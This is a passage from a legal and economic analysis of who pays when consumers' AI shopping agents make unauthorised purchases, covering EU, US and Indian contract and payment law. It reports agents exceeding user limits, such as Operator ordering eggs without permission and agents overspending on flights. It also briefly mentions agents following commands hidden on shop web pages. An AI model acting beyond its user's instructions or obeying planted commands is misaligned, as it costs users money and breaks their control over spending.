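The European Law Institute's Model Rules deal with "Contract I", between the consumer and the supplier of her digital assistant, and "Contract II", between the consumer and the business she buys from. Article 22 concerns Contract II. When it stops an assistant's action from counting as the consumer's, the seller bears the loss instead of the consumer.

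The rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). A seller that loses a sale because an assistant malfunctioned is an obvious third party, so the supplier's liability could substitute for the missing warranty. How much the seller recovered would depend on how compensation is calculated, since the airline's loss in variant B can be measured as $1,300 or $100.

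At the institute's webinar, Sophia Tang suggested that some of the liability provisions may be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation. The institute says businesses' obligations are scaled to their size. This partly addresses her concern, but lighter duties on small suppliers also give their customers less protection.

Other duties could support a consumer's own claim against the supplier. Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, and article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about problematic trading partners they become aware of. If a supplier knew that a shop planted commands on its pages and didn't warn its customers, a customer whose agent followed those commands would have a good argument that the supplier should pay.

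Slides from a 2023 University of Reading seminar on the same project treat an assistant's unexpected decision as a defect in performance under Contract I. They apply existing EU law, the directive on digital content and services, which requires a digital service to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect. The slides also question whether the remedies are adequate.

The directive lets the consumer have the service fixed, pay less for it or end the contract. If her agent costs €10 a month, a €10 refund covers little of the loss from an unwanted €1,700 ticket, and if the agent is free, there is no price to reduce. The directive leaves compensation for further losses to each member state.

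It may also be hard to show that the agent was defective. A spending limit that doesn't work is clearly a defect. But an agent that misreads one instruction in a hundred might still be as good as consumers can reasonably expect, even if one of those errors loses a user a lot of money. The directive does help with proof, because a supplier of a continuing service generally has to show that the service worked as it should during the period in question.

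Busch expects questions about agents' liability to also overlap with product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. An unwanted ticket is a purely financial loss, so the directive doesn't cover it for either the user or the airline.

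### The duties in the AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* would impose duties directly on consumers' agents. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

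The discussion draft of June, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), spells out the duties. An agent must:

- not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, benefit itself at her expense, or cause her harm that is reasonably foreseeable
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position
- keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her on request
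- not pass her authority to another company's agent without her express permission.

An agent that receives authority in this way owes the user the same duties. The last duty seems to be worded for systems that another company operates, so a provider could probably still divide a task among copies of an agent that it runs itself. The ban on self-dealing also has limits. A summary by Senator Mark Warner's office suggests that agents might earn money from affiliate links, provided they don't put the consumer's interests second.

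Nobody can waive these duties by contract or consent. Buying either flight would breach them. The $460 ticket broke an instruction to spend less than $400, and the draft makes no exception for purchases that the agent's settings allowed.

The user would not necessarily get her money back after a breach. The draft places the duties on the agent, which is software. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply, but the draft attributes the agent's violations to the provider only when they form a "pattern or practice", so a single $1,900 ticket would not qualify.

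The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the draft. A user could complain to the commission, but the draft gives her no express right to sue. The commission can ask courts to order refunds when companies break its consumer protection rules, and it would probably have the same power here, but it is unlikely to sue over a single plane ticket. It would have more reason to act if a faulty update hit thousands of customers, because the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation for fines.

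The duties would also cover only agents' dealings with platforms that have more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. A large travel marketplace might qualify, but many airlines' own websites would not.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill leaves open when an agent binds its user and how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses from unauthorised purchases. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The group's task lists harm to businesses and the government, but not to consumers.

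### What each rule costs in the two flights

The table compares four combinations of rules. It assumes that no flight under $400 was on sale, so an agent that followed its instructions would have bought nothing. In variant A, the user takes the flight if the contract binds her and returns the ticket if it doesn't. If she returns it, the airline resells the seat for $430, though it could have sold it to someone else for $460. In variant B, she cancels within a day and doesn't fly, and the airline resells the seat for $600, as before.

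| Rule | Variant A: $460 | Variant B: $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| The contract binds the user, and the provider owes nothing | User pays $460, or $60 more than she wanted | User loses $1,900 |
| The law releases the user, and the provider owes nothing | Airline refunds $460 and loses $30 | Airline refunds $1,900 and loses $1,300 of expected income, or $100 compared with never getting the order |
| The contract binds the user, and the provider compensates her | Provider pays user $60 | Provider pays user $1,900 |
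| The law releases the user, and the provider compensates the airline | Provider pays airline $30 | Provider pays airline $1,300 or $100, depending on the measure |

In variant B, the provider pays most when the contract binds the user and the provider has to reimburse her. The airline then keeps $1,900 for a seat she isn't using and resells it for $600. If the law instead releases her and the provider pays only what the airline lost by relying on the order, it owes $100. That $100 is the real cost of the mistake, so the other $1,800 the airline keeps under the first rule is a windfall.

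This is a good argument for combining release with provider liability, but it depends on early notice. If the user discovers the ticket after the plane has left, the airline has lost the $700 that another passenger would have paid, so the provider owes $700 even under the lower measure of damages.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The economic case for making the provider pay comes from accident law. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take the precautions that are worth their cost. For AI agents, the argument depends on who can foresee an error, who can prevent it and who can insure against it, and this varies with the kind of error.

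A provider can see mistakes across all its customers. If a limit check fails once in 10,000 purchases, the provider can find this in its records, but a user might shop for decades without seeing it happen. The user knows much more about what she wants. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she expected. She could have avoided this by typing a price, but the provider knows that people leave such details out and could make the agent ask.

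The case for making the provider bear losses in order to prevent them is clearer when the fault is in its code. Suppose that the limit check fails once in 10,000 purchases, that each failure costs $500 on average, and that a user makes 20 purchases a year. Her expected loss is $1 a year, too little to justify an hour of testing. If the provider has a million such users, the failures cost them $1 million a year. Testing that costs $200,000 and prevents half the failures would save $500,000. The provider has a much stronger reason to pay for that testing if it bears the losses than if its customers do.

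Drawing on commercial practice, FBT Gibbons similarly expects the allocation of loss to depend largely on who designed the permissions and the logic that turns a broad instruction into a particular purchase. This could help providers that offer clear controls and honest explanations, and hurt careless ones. The firm adds that companies already allocate risk through product design. For example, an app that buys silently below a certain amount leaves customers with more of the risk unless it protects them in some other way.

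*Agents Aren't Agents* doubts that liability will make agents much safer. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a language model, and even a conscientious provider may be unable to correct behaviour that researchers don't understand well. Providers might also respond by deleting their records or splitting a system among several companies. The difficulty of correction matters little for a failed spending limit, which is ordinary software that engineers know how to test. It matters more for misread instructions and for commands that strangers hide on web pages. In those cases, making the provider pay might do more to compensate users than to prevent mistakes, although a provider can still make its agent ask more questions or refuse purchases it handles badly.

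A separate rule should cover deleted records. FBT Gibbons lists the evidence that will decide most disputes: the user's instruction, the settings when the agent acted, the path the agent took, the seller's terms at that moment and the payment authorisation. A provider usually holds the first three. If it can't produce them, a court could presume that the agent did not follow the user's instruction. The AI AGENT Act draft would require most of this information to be recorded, but it would also let users have their records deleted. A user who did so should not benefit from the presumption.

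Sellers can avoid some losses too. The airline in variant B couldn't have prevented the mistake, but only it can resell the seat. If it received $1,300 whether or not it tried, it would have no reason to try. Any compensation should therefore exclude what it could reasonably have earned by reselling the seat. If a shop's own page hides the fees or misleads the agent, the shop can avoid the loss more easily than anyone else.

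Insurance is mostly a reason to make the provider bear the loss, since it can spread the $1 million in the example across its customers for $1 each. But software failures tend to affect many customers at once. If a faulty update made agents buy 5,000 tickets at $1,500 too much each, the loss would be $7.5 million in an afternoon. That could bankrupt a small provider, and insurers would probably limit their cover. FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms may accept liability up to a cap to win customers' trust. A cap would make the risk easier to insure, but someone else would have to bear the losses above it.

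Small mistakes are not worth insuring. Under the earlier assumptions, an agent makes 200 purchases a year at $40 each, and four go wrong, each costing the user $8. Handling a claim would cost more than $8. It would therefore make sense for users to bear small losses and for providers to cover large ones. Bearing small losses would also give users a reason to write clear instructions.

The cheapest-avoider argument supports making providers pay when an agent breaks a recorded limit or a clear instruction and the loss is substantial. The argument is much weaker when the instruction is vague.

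### When the user keeps what the agent bought

A user who isn't bound can still choose to adopt the contract. Under the Restatement, she ratifies an unauthorised act by agreeing to it afterwards, or by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests she agrees. She must know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so in variant B she can't take the $1,900 flight and offer the airline $500.

The doctrine fits software awkwardly because it assumes that a person or company acted as the agent. A court could reach much the same result by treating the user's conduct as acceptance of a new offer. If it found no agreement, it could still make the user pay for the benefit she received.

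How much she owes then depends on when she learned the price. If she saw it and could have refused the ticket but boarded anyway, she should owe the full $1,900. If she learned it only after landing, she never agreed to it, and a fair payment might be closer to the $400 she was willing to spend.

Users don't always have a choice about keeping what an agent buys without permission. When OpenAI's Operator ordered eggs without Geoffrey Fowler's permission, a customer in his position might have had no practical way to return them. Putting them in the fridge would be weak evidence that he accepted the price of $31.43, much weaker than ordering another dozen at the same price.

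Ratification normally also ends the principal's claim against the agent for exceeding its authority, but the Restatement makes an exception when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. That exception would matter a good deal for AI agents, because a user who can't get her $1,900 back may sensibly take the flight instead of wasting it. She should still be able to claim the extra $1,500 from the provider.

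### Purchases that users merely regret

Any right to disown an agent's purchase will tempt some people to use it on purchases they authorised. For example, the first platform to use Pine Labs' protocol lets users have an agent buy gold at a target price. Suppose the agent buys $1,000 of gold, and the price is then equally likely to rise or fall by 10%. A user who can keep the gold after a rise and disown it after a fall gains $50 on average, at the seller's expense.

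An objective test reduces the temptation to disown a purchase because it lost value. In their draft terms for businesses, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe the actions that release a party as "not merely 'unwanted', but 'unexpected'". A user whose settings allowed the gold purchase could cite only the fall in price, while a user whose agent broke a recorded limit could cite the record.

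Deadlines also help, and they should depend on what the agent bought. A day may be reasonable for a plane ticket several weeks ahead. For gold, even an hour may be too long, because it lets the user see which way the price is moving.

American agency law also limits a user's ability to wait and see whether a doubtful purchase turns out well before she adopts, or ratifies, it. Under the Restatement, the seller can withdraw before she ratifies, and she can't ratify once circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the deal would be unfair. If the $1,900 fare rises to $2,500 before she ratifies, the airline can cancel the unauthorised sale. English courts, by contrast, have since 1889 generally treated ratification as taking effect from the date of the original contract, so a seller's withdrawal in the meantime fails.

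If the provider has to pay for its agent's mistakes, it also has a reason to check users' claims. It can check them better than an airline can, because it has the user's instruction and can see whether the same user denies authorizing a purchase every month. However, the provider would be judging claims against itself.

*Agents Aren't Agents* suggests that a provider could abuse that position by getting the user's approval after the agent has acted, then treating a bad result as her own decision. A tap on "Your trip is booked, OK?" should not count as ratification. The user would need to see that the ticket cost $1,900, that her limit was $500 and that she could still refuse it.

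## Whether the payment can be reversed

A user who wants her money back will probably call her bank before she considers suing. The bank has to decide whether she authorised the payment, not whether she has a contract with the airline. Different laws govern these two questions, and the answers can conflict.

Suppose an agent books the hotel room its user wanted but pays with her flatmate's card, which he had saved in her browser. The user has a valid contract with the hotel, but her flatmate did not authorise the payment. If his bank reverses the charge, she still owes the hotel for the room.

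The opposite can happen in variant B. A statute might release the user from buying the $1,900 ticket because it exceeded her agent's $500 limit, while payment law still treats the charge as authorised because she gave the agent access to her account. The bank would not have to refund her, and she would have to recover the fare from the airline.

Winning a payment dispute doesn't cancel a debt either. If the contract for the $460 ticket in variant A binds her and her bank reverses the payment, the airline can cancel her seat or pursue her for the price.

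### Bank transfers in the United States

Regulation E protects American consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically, including by debit card. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500. If she does not report unauthorised transfers on a bank statement within 60 days, she can lose everything a thief takes after that.

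These limits cover only unauthorised transfers. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines these as transfers by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device" for her account, until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs and "other means" of starting a transfer as access devices, so a bank password almost certainly counts as one.

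Under an official comment on the regulation, account holders are liable even when someone they gave their card to exceeds the agreed limit. If a woman gives her brother her debit card to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $800, she bears the full $800.

Handing a password to software has the same effect for the user, though this is less obvious because the exclusion mentions only a "person". The regulation's text, reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is the user's tool, she made the transfer herself. If its provider made the transfer, the provider is an organisation to which she gave access. And if the software somehow acted on its own, no "person other than the consumer" made the transfer, so it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer.

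Goodwin, a US law firm, reaches the same conclusion in its briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. It considers it largely settled that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible to the bank for the resulting payments, unless the bank has received notice that the user has withdrawn permission or has breached its own security procedures.

The user has a better claim if a thief takes control of the agent and sends himself her money, because the thief is a person and she never gave him access. A payment prompted by text planted on a web page is harder to classify, because the agent makes it itself with credentials she gave it. The bank could compare this to a scam in which the customer sends the money.

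Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, has the opposite worry, that banks will unwittingly insure agents' mistakes. It points out that banks are also responsible for "incorrect" transfers. That term seems unlikely to cover variant B, where the bank paid exactly the amount the agent requested. If the user had registered the $500 limit with the bank itself and the bank ignored it, she would have a much stronger argument.

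The rule on notice matters most when an agent keeps making the same mistake. If it starts sending wrong payments at 9 a.m. and the customer calls the bank at noon, she bears the losses from before the call and the bank bears any after it. Deleting the agent's app does not count as notice to the bank. She should also change her password, since the agent may still be able to log in as her.

### Credit cards

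Regulation Z covers credit cards and also limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Its definition of unauthorised use is narrower in one respect, because the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* requires that the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and that the cardholder received no benefit. A user who takes the $1,900 flight has received a benefit, so the charge does not count as unauthorised.

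State or other applicable law determines whether authority exists, so a state statute on AI agents could affect the answer. But under an official comment, a cardholder who gives her card to a family member or coworker to make purchases is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until she tells the card issuer to stop accepting the card from them. A bank would surely apply the same reasoning to an AI agent. The cardholder could reply that the comment, like Regulation E, refers to a person, but a court that sees the agent as her tool would probably treat the purchase as her own.

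Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute a credit card charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

This right is easier to use for parcels than for plane tickets, because a user can refuse a box of headphones at the door, but an airline e-mails a ticket seconds after payment. The regulation also counts acceptance by the consumer's "designee", which might include her agent's provider. If it does, the agent may have accepted the ticket for her as soon as it paid.

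Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user might say she never authorised a connection that nobody could make. But a complaint about delivery would be weak, because the airline is offering exactly the flights it sold.

Goodwin also expects some customers who merely dislike an agent's choice to claim that they never accepted it. In practice, the seller loses the money when such a claim succeeds, and a seller with too many reversed payments can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Large sellers can shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but smaller ones will find that harder.

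A third right lets a cardholder raise against the card issuer the same defences she has against the seller, up to the amount she has not yet paid off. She must first try to settle the matter with the seller, and the purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her home. Where an online purchase "takes place" depends on state law. If a statute released the user from the contract for the $1,900 ticket, this right would be her best way to get a refund through the bank.

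Debit card users lack most of these rights under federal law, but the card networks voluntarily offer more protection. They promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised purchases and let banks reverse some disputed payments. But zero liability is little help if the agent's purchase counts as authorised under the network's rules, as it does under the regulation.

American Express is introducing purchase protection for transactions by AI agents, alongside controls such as spending limits, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that no other credit card provider covered incorrect purchases by agents. American Express is well placed to offer this because it can check the purchase against the limits the cardholder gave it.

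Visa instead puts duties on the provider of agentic payments. According to Goodwin, Visa's new rules require the provider to register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Following those rules probably protects the provider from network fines but not from a claim by its own customer.

### Payments by businesses

If the user is a company paying by bank transfer, state law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies instead of Regulation E, and it generally gives the customer less protection. If the company and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment.

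However, Article 4A requires the bank to have followed any written instruction from the customer restricting which payment orders it may accept. The bank must have received the instruction in time to act on it, and the instruction must not conflict with the bank's agreement with the customer. A company could therefore tell its bank in writing not to accept any order above $500 from its travel agent software. If the bank paid $1,900 anyway, it could not rely on having followed the security procedure. The result is close to the outside rule, under which an agent cannot bind its user beyond its settings, but it protects the company only if the bank knows the limit.

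### Consent in EU payment law

Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she agreed with her bank. If she didn't consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. She must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank must prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough to show that she authorised it.

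She bears at most €50 of the loss when someone has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other means of payment. She pays nothing if she could not have noticed the loss beforehand, or if the bank did not require strong authentication. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she broke her security duties deliberately or through gross negligence. The directive's example of gross negligence is keeping a PIN beside the card where anyone can see it.

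A user who types her bank password into an AI agent takes a similar risk. Because she does it on purpose, the bank may not need to prove gross negligence. She is much better protected if the agent's provider is a licensed payment initiation service, a firm that starts payments from customers' accounts. The directive obliges banks to work with such firms. If one of them makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, and the firm then compensates the bank if the firm was responsible.

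All this assumes that the payment was unauthorised, which is uncertain in variant B. If the bank asked the user to approve $1,900 to the airline and she did, she consented, however carelessly she read the request. If the agent used a standing permission instead, the answer depends on what she and the bank agreed. A permission with a $500 limit does not cover $1,900, but one that lets the agent make any payment with a valid credential probably does, even if the agent's app has a lower limit that the bank never received.

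EU law also allows refunds of some payments that the customer authorised. If the seller initiates a payment, the customer can reclaim it within eight weeks when her authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. The bank must consider her past spending, the terms of her account and the circumstances. This rule fits a user who saved her card with an airline in January and whose agent spent $1,900 there in March. The airline would argue that the agent's order stated the exact price, and she would reply that the only permission she gave herself did not state a price.

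The EU plans to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. Under the proposal, the regulation would apply 18 months after it enters into force, so payments made in 2026 still fall under the 2015 directive.

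The proposal keeps both the customer's €50 share of the loss and the use of consent to decide whether a payment was authorised. Its best-known addition is a refund for consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank. The refund doesn't cover a payment made because an agent misread a budget, since nobody impersonated the bank. A web page that fools the agent with a fake message from the bank is a closer case, but the proposal covers manipulation of the consumer, who never saw the message.

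Customers can already reclaim an ordinary euro direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, and the proposal would extend that right to card payments that a seller initiates. This less noticed change could matter more for AI agents, because users could recover money from an agent's bad purchase without proving anything about the agent's limits. But they could also reclaim money for purchases they merely regretted, which would leave sellers such as airlines and gold dealers unsure for eight weeks whether they could keep the payment.

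These differences will not disappear soon. Several participants at an August 2026 roundtable on agentic payments expected "walled gardens" along national lines, according to a summary published by the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

### India's proposed split

A proposal in India would divide losses according to who controlled the step that failed. Vaughn (2026), in *India Eyes AI-Driven UPI Payments as NPCI Weighs Agent Protocol*, calls the principle "liability follows control":

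- Banks pay for failures of authentication.
- Payment service providers pay for errors in carrying out the payment.
- Merchants pay for misrepresentation.
- AI providers pay for transactions outside the user's authenticated instructions.

The current limits on India's UPI system would block both flights, so this example uses a grocery order. A user tells her agent to buy rice for up to ₹800, and it buys sweets for ₹4,000. The agent's provider pays because the agent ignored her instruction. The shop would pay if it had described a 1 kg bag as 10 kg, and the firm running the payment app would pay if the app had charged her twice.

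Under Vaughn's proposal, a consumer could get her money back without first finding out whose software failed. That is probably the proposal's most valuable feature, since users rarely know. It implies that one firm must refund her and then recover the money from the others, as a European bank does when a payment initiation service makes an unauthorised payment. Vaughn doesn't say which firm should pay the refund.

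The word "instructions" is ambiguous in the same way as in variant A. The provider would pay for the overspending on the $460 ticket if the word means what the user typed, but would owe nothing if it means the settings she confirmed with her PIN. It is also hard to decide which firm had control when two contribute to a mistake, for instance when a shop's confusing page leads a badly tested agent to order twice.

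The proposal has no legal force, and Vaughn names no author for it. While NPCI works on liability rules for its postponed agent protocol, Indian users rely mainly on the Reserve Bank's general rules on unauthorised payments. Under the 2017 version, a customer who shares her payment credentials bears the loss until she reports it, much as in the United States.

### What banks said in late 2026

American banks have mostly responded by restricting what agents can do. In October 2026, four of the largest let outside agents view customer accounts but not move money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Citi later added a warning about third-party agents to its online user agreement, as PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported in November.

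*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting access until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase fears that thousands of "rogue agents" could gain access. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need clarifying.

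Liability is probably not the whole explanation, because if Goodwin is right, US law already holds the customer responsible for most of an agent's mistakes. Albu describes another reason for banks to worry, which is that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay interest. One economist estimates that paying 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo a combined $47 billion a year. Hacked agents could still leave banks with losses, though. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in June said banks had not built their fraud controls for software acting as the customer.

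Some agents still get past the restrictions. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that many customers give an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. These customers have the weakest claim under Regulation E because they gave the agent the means of access themselves.

In September a group of global banks warned about the safety risks of shopping through AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a local news report on the warning, says the banks think a customer may have to pay if she authorised an agent to shop and it misunderstood her.

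The November panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company, discussed why banks struggle to judge these cases. PYMNTS reports two problems from the panel besides the bank's inability to see the user's limit: credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, and an agent sent to make one purchase may get access to far more of the account than it needs. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. India has proposed the same rule, which, unlike a refund by the bank, doesn't depend on what the bank could see.

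### The two flights by method of payment

The table shows whether the user's bank has to return the money if she hadn't warned it about the agent, reports the purchase the same day and doesn't take the flight. The last column adds a statute with an unconditional outside rule, under which the $1,900 ticket doesn't bind her even though the airline never saw her limit.

| Method of payment | Variant A: $460 | Variant B: $1,900 | Effect of the outside rule in variant B |
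|---|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer | No | No | None on the bank, but she can claim the fare from the airline |
| US credit card | Probably not | Probably not | She may be able to use the lack of a contract as a defence against the card issuer |
| EU payment that she approved in her bank's app | No | No | Probably none, since she approved the price herself |
| EU payment that the airline initiated using a saved card | Probably not | Perhaps, since the fare was far above what she could expect | Her claim becomes stronger, because the law now treats the $500 setting as the agent's limit |

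If the outside rule applied only where the seller could check the limit, it would not change any of these results, because the app never sent the $500 limit to the airline. If the airline had received the limit and ignored it, the last column would apply again.

In variant A, the inside rule, which binds the user to purchases within the settings, would prevent her from disputing a credit card charge as unauthorised, because the agent would have had authority to spend the $460. The rule would change nothing for a US bank transfer, where she already had no claim.

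A presumption written only for contracts therefore leaves many users seeking a refund from the airline, without the bank's help. That is inconvenient with a domestic airline, but users could lose their money if the seller is foreign and has stopped answering e-mails. A legislature could extend the presumption to payments by treating a limit registered with the bank as advance notice that anything above it is unauthorised. Regulation E already moves the loss to the bank once the customer withdraws permission, and federal law lets states give consumers more protection than the regulation does. The bank would need to receive the limit in a form its systems can enforce, but it could then usually refuse the $1,900 payment, so no refund would be needed.

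## Which rules the parties may change, and who sets the figures

Nobody could waive the duties in the AI AGENT Act draft, but UNCITRAL lets the parties exclude its article 8 altogether. A presumption about authority, a spending cap or a confirmation threshold could likewise be either mandatory or open to exclusion by the parties.

### What defaults are for

The simplest reason for a default is to save people effort. If most users want their agents to ask before spending more than $200, a law that makes $200 the threshold saves them from arranging it, and everyone else can pick another figure. Lawyers call this a majoritarian default. Setting one requires knowing what most people want, and there is little evidence of what most users want from AI agents. The threshold formula gave figures from $10 to $350 on plausible assumptions, so a single figure would fit many users badly.

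Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default that most parties would not want. When one side gains by withholding information the other needs, a default that is bad for the informed side gives it a reason to share the information and negotiate a different term. Ayres and Gertner call this a "penalty default".

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, reasoning that it had not known the mill would stay shut without the part. The ruling gives a miller with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

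With AI agents, each side knows something different. The user knows that her budget is $400. Under the inside rule, she has to pay for the $460 ticket if she left her setting at $500, so she has a reason to enter $400 where the seller's system can check it. But this penalty can only influence people who know about it. A miller who ships parts regularly can learn the rule, while many shoppers would discover it only by losing $60.

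The provider knows how often its agent overspends and who pays it commission. A penalty default would make the provider cover all overspending unless the user agrees otherwise. Suppose a careless provider's agent overspends by $100 on 1% of purchases, and a careful provider's agent does so on 0.1%. For a user who makes 200 purchases a year, the default would cost the careless provider $200 and the careful one $20. The careful provider can accept that cost and advertise the guarantee. The careless one has to raise its price or ask customers to take the risk, and customers can learn something about its agent from either step.

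This fails if the careless provider can shift the risk in a clause deep in the contract, because shoppers then can't tell the two products apart. A penalty default therefore also needs a rule for how the parties can opt out of it.

### Making it harder to opt out

*Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) calls these further rules "altering rules". Where both sides understand the deal, a few clear words should be enough to opt out. The law can demand more where people may give up a protection without understanding it, such as prescribed wording, a separate signature or even a short test.

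The EU's directive on digital content and services already contains an altering rule of this kind. A supplier can provide less than consumers may reasonably expect only if it tells the consumer exactly which feature falls short and the consumer accepts this "expressly and separately". A provider whose agent doesn't always enforce spending limits could not rely on its general terms to excuse this. It would have to point out the defect at sign-up and ask the consumer to accept it separately, which few providers would want to do.

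Companies can get around a default rule by persuading customers to waive it, as American banks did with overdraft fees. Since 2010, Regulation E has barred banks from charging these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer opts in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis 2013) describes how banks promoted opting in. The customers who overdrew most often, and who paid most of the fees, were the most likely to agree, so the default stayed in place mainly for people who hardly needed it.

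An AI agent's provider is even better placed to do this. It designs the screen where the user changes her limit, and it can ask "Raise your limit to $2,000 to get this fare?" when she most wants to say yes. A stronger altering rule would let her raise the limit only by typing the new figure herself when she isn't making a purchase, and the increase would lapse after a set time. She could still buy the expensive fare by approving that one purchase, so the rule would hinder her little in an emergency.

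### A clause that leaves everything with the user

Robinhood says customers are "ultimately responsible" for what their agents buy. Its card is an American product, but a provider could use the same wording in a contract with European consumers, so the statement is worth checking against EU law.

The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms covers consumer contract terms that the parties have not individually negotiated, including almost everything in an app's terms of service. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a "significant imbalance" at the consumer's expense. In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice said that national courts should compare the consumer's position under the term with her position under national law without it. They should also ask whether a supplier dealing fairly could have expected her to accept the term in a real negotiation.

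In variant A, the clause might be upheld. The user chose a $500 limit and the agent spent $460. A reasonable person might agree to be liable for purchases within her own settings, though less readily if she had asked the agent to stay under $400. In variant B, the provider's limit failed. Without the clause, the user would have a claim for a defective service, and it is hard to imagine anyone giving up that claim for nothing. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly.

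A court that finds a term unfair has to strike it out and generally can't rewrite it to make it milder, as the Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012). A provider whose clause makes the user answerable for everything could therefore lose the clause's protection in variant A as well, so it would do better to write a narrower clause.

The provider could reply that "ultimately responsible" means only that the customer has to pay her card bill, and that she may still sue over a faulty agent. Under the directive, the reading that favours the consumer prevails when a term is unclear, so a court might accept this. The clause would then be lawful, but it would not protect the provider from her claim.

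The comparison in *Aziz* starts from national law, so the default matters even when the parties are free to change it. If a statute makes providers bear overspending, a standard term that shifts the loss to the user is more likely to be found unfair. If the statute instead puts the loss on the user, a term that repeats it is normally exempt from review, because the directive excludes terms that reflect legislation. An EU country that chose a provider-friendly default would therefore weaken consumer protection both by putting the loss on consumers and by shielding terms that repeat the default from review.

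None of this releases the user from paying for the $1,900 ticket, because the clause is in her contract with the provider, not in the airline's terms. American consumers have less help. US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but usually only if the bargaining process was unfair and the result is very one-sided. Federal law also forbids consumers to waive their rights over electronic transfers, but those rights seldom cover an agent's mistakes.

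### Why firms get more freedom

UNCITRAL's Model Law and the draft model terms for businesses leave most of these choices to the parties. Two companies that trade every week can decide who bears the risk of an unexpected outcome and adjust their prices accordingly. They also have staff who can be expected to read what they are sent.

American sales law makes a similar distinction between merchants and consumers. If one merchant sends another a written confirmation of an oral deal, and the recipient has reason to know its contents and doesn't object within ten days, the recipient can no longer use its lack of a signature as a defense. This rule doesn't apply to consumers. Similarly, a short period for objecting to agents' purchases could suit firms but be unfair to a shopper who is on holiday.

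But a one-person bakery that accepts a provider's terms is no more likely to read them than a consumer is. German courts address this by also reviewing standard terms in contracts between businesses, though they make more allowance for commercial practice.

Under American commercial payment law, a bank generally can't use its contract to avoid Article 4A's rules on security procedures. A company can instruct its bank to refuse orders above $500, but a bank that drafts the account agreement can make such instructions ineffective.

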